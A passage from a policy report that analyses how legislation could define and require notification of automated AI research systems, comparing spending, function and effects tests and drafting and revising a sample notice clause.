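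Their sample wording applies to anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on "covered" AI research and development. If a leading AI company owned Version A, the law would therefore apply to the company from the first day, even if it never released the model. But research is covered only if it is aimed at models that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" at about the level of typical human thinking or above. Money spent building Version A would probably not count towards the $1 billion, but money spent running it might, if it was used to develop better general models.

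A small company could stay far below that figure. Training Version A would cost about $7 million. At the same chip speed and price, running 100,000 copies for a year would cost

(4.4×10^25) / (4×10^14 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $61 million.

Even multiplying that amount by ten, because chips are less efficient when generating text, gives a total of only $610 million. The copies would also need computing power for experiments, which could bring an ambitious company's total above $1 billion, though a more patient company could do a great deal of research for less.

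Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, and they leave aside narrow systems such as software that classifies images or processes insurance claims. They are more confident about dealing with companies that split their spending among subsidiaries, because courts can already look through such arrangements. In a separate draft statute, Ball treats companies as affiliates if one controls another, and holding a quarter of the voting interests counts as control.

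The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9925 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), defines a "large frontier developer" by both its finances and its models. The developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It must also have trained, or started training, a frontier model, which the bill defines using California's three breadth conditions and a threshold of 10^26 operations. Version A's owner would fail those model conditions however much it spent. The responsible official could raise the compute and spending thresholds but could not lower them as dangerous systems became cheaper to train.

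The table compares the three approaches by Schuett's standards, applied to a law meant to give early warning of automated AI research.

| Standard | Dangerous functions | Effects | Developer's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Depends on the wording | Good, if the harm is serious | Fair; includes a large company's harmless work |
| Not under-inclusive | Misses functions not on the list | Misses everything until harm occurs | Misses small companies |
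| Precise | Weak without an agreed measure | Good for deaths and damage, poor for forecasts | Good |
| Understandable | Fair | Good | Good |
| Practicable | Requires testing | Easy only afterwards | Good; uses company accounts |
| Flexible | The list ages | Good | The dollar figure ages |

Developer tests are the easiest to administer and suit the largest companies. But only a function test can identify Version A before it causes harm, regardless of who owns it.

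### The case for leaving narrow systems out

Many drafters exclude narrow systems deliberately. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* gives one reason, which is that a regulator can check a single-task tool against its purpose, while people can adapt a general model to uses its developer never planned. A regulator reviewing software that scores loan applications knows who might suffer and what an unfair result looks like, but would have to consider every use people might find for a general model.

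Existing rules also cover much of what narrow tools do. Lending law still applies when a bank uses software to choose its borrowers, and a medicine designed by Version D would still need clinical trials. An AI law on top of these rules might add paperwork without making anybody safer.

Broad definitions can also cover ordinary activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that covered both narrow and general AI used in "consequential" decisions, including hiring. They argue that a company might have needed a written risk plan just to post a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees it. A law about "AI that conducts research" could similarly cover the software that sorts an observatory's images of galaxies, and a university department is less able than an AI company to pay for lawyers. Salib adds that restrictions on self-improvement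 could impede discoveries that would help make AI safe.

One compromise is to exclude only the most clearly narrow systems. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, excludes AI built exclusively for "a single, well-defined task within a constrained operational environment". This exclusion covers a chess program but not Version A, because nobody can define a research project's tasks in advance.

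### Why automated AI research is different

The arguments for exclusion are fairly strong for Version D, whose products go to regulators who know how to test them, but much weaker for Versions A to C. No agency approves new machine-learning methods the way drug regulators approve medicines. Versions A to C also produce more AI, which may well be general, so a regulator assessing what Version A might lead to would face the same unpredictable range of uses that justifies special rules for general models.

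A law confined to systems that can do AI research from beginning to end would also impose a smaller burden, because few organisations have such a system, while millions of people use narrow software. The law could exclude the observatory.

If Version A designs a large general model and its owner sells it, existing definitions will cover that model. Waiting to regulate the successors is therefore reasonable for a company that releases everything it builds, but it fails if the successors stay in-house or if better algorithms keep them below the compute thresholds. The draft treaty on superintelligence warns that once an AI system can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which would require more invasive measures. It is therefore easier to act before such systems are common.

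Salib's main argument is that AI systems will not want to improve themselves, contrary to the usual accounts of how an intelligence explosion begins. Even if he is right, Version A does not need a motive of its own, because its owner tells it to build better AI.

### A sample clause

The clause below is this report's own illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. It is meant to give a regulator early warning that somebody has automated AI research. It requires only a notice, so that mistakes in its scope do little harm. Its description of the function comes almost word for word from the House monitoring bill.

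> Anyone who builds an automated AI research system must notify the regulator within 30 days of first using or supplying it. "Automated AI research system" means one or more computer programs, working together, that can autonomously conduct or facilitate artificial intelligence research or development. This definition applies regardless of the range of the programs' other abilities or the computation used to train them.

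This definition covers Versions A and B. It also covers Version C, because it treats programs that work together as one system. It leaves out Version D, which designs molecules, so a legislature worried about chemical weapons would need a separate clause.

The word "facilitate" makes the definition too broad. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, works without supervision, and every AI laboratory needs one. A tuning program is an even clearer case. Before engineers train a model, they have to choose settings, such as how far each step of training may change its parameters. The program tries one combination after another, using the scores to pick the next, and this is certainly AI development. A coding assistant also facilitates AI development. The regulator would receive notices from much of the software industry and could easily miss the one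 about Version A.

That is the worst error in the draft. A revision can fix it by replacing the second sentence:

> "Automated AI research system" means one or more computer programs, working together, that can take an AI research project from an open question to a tested result without a person directing the individual steps. The programs must be able to form hypotheses that no person has listed in advance, design and run experiments to test them, and use the results to decide what to try next.

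| System | Should the clause cover it? | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions A, B and C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version D | No | No | No |
| Compiler | No | Arguably yes | No |
| Tuning program | No | Yes | No |
| Coding assistant | Only if it can do research alone | Yes | Only if it can do research alone |

The definition now excludes the compiler, because it forms no hypotheses, and the tuning program, because an engineer has already listed the settings and the range of values to try. It also excludes an assistant that writes the functions a programmer asks for. It may cover the strongest coding agents of 2026, since Anthropic's agents designed all their own experiments in the supervision project. That seems right, and the company would have to file only one notice for each system, however many customers it had.

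The revised clause is still somewhat too broad because it sets no standard for the quality of the research. It would cover The AI Scientist, despite that system's mixed record with reviewers. Requiring the skill of a professional researcher would exclude it, but the regulator would then need the agreed measure that Khan says does not exist.

More seriously, the revised clause misses systems that do most of the research but not all of it. Version A's owner could have an employee choose each experiment from a list the model had drawn up, then argue that a person was directing the steps. An honest company could also stay outside the clause while its progress accelerated sharply, as Anthropic's did while people still handled the most important parts of training. Changing "without a person directing" to "with little human direction" would cover more of these cases but would also reopen the argument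 over every coding assistant.
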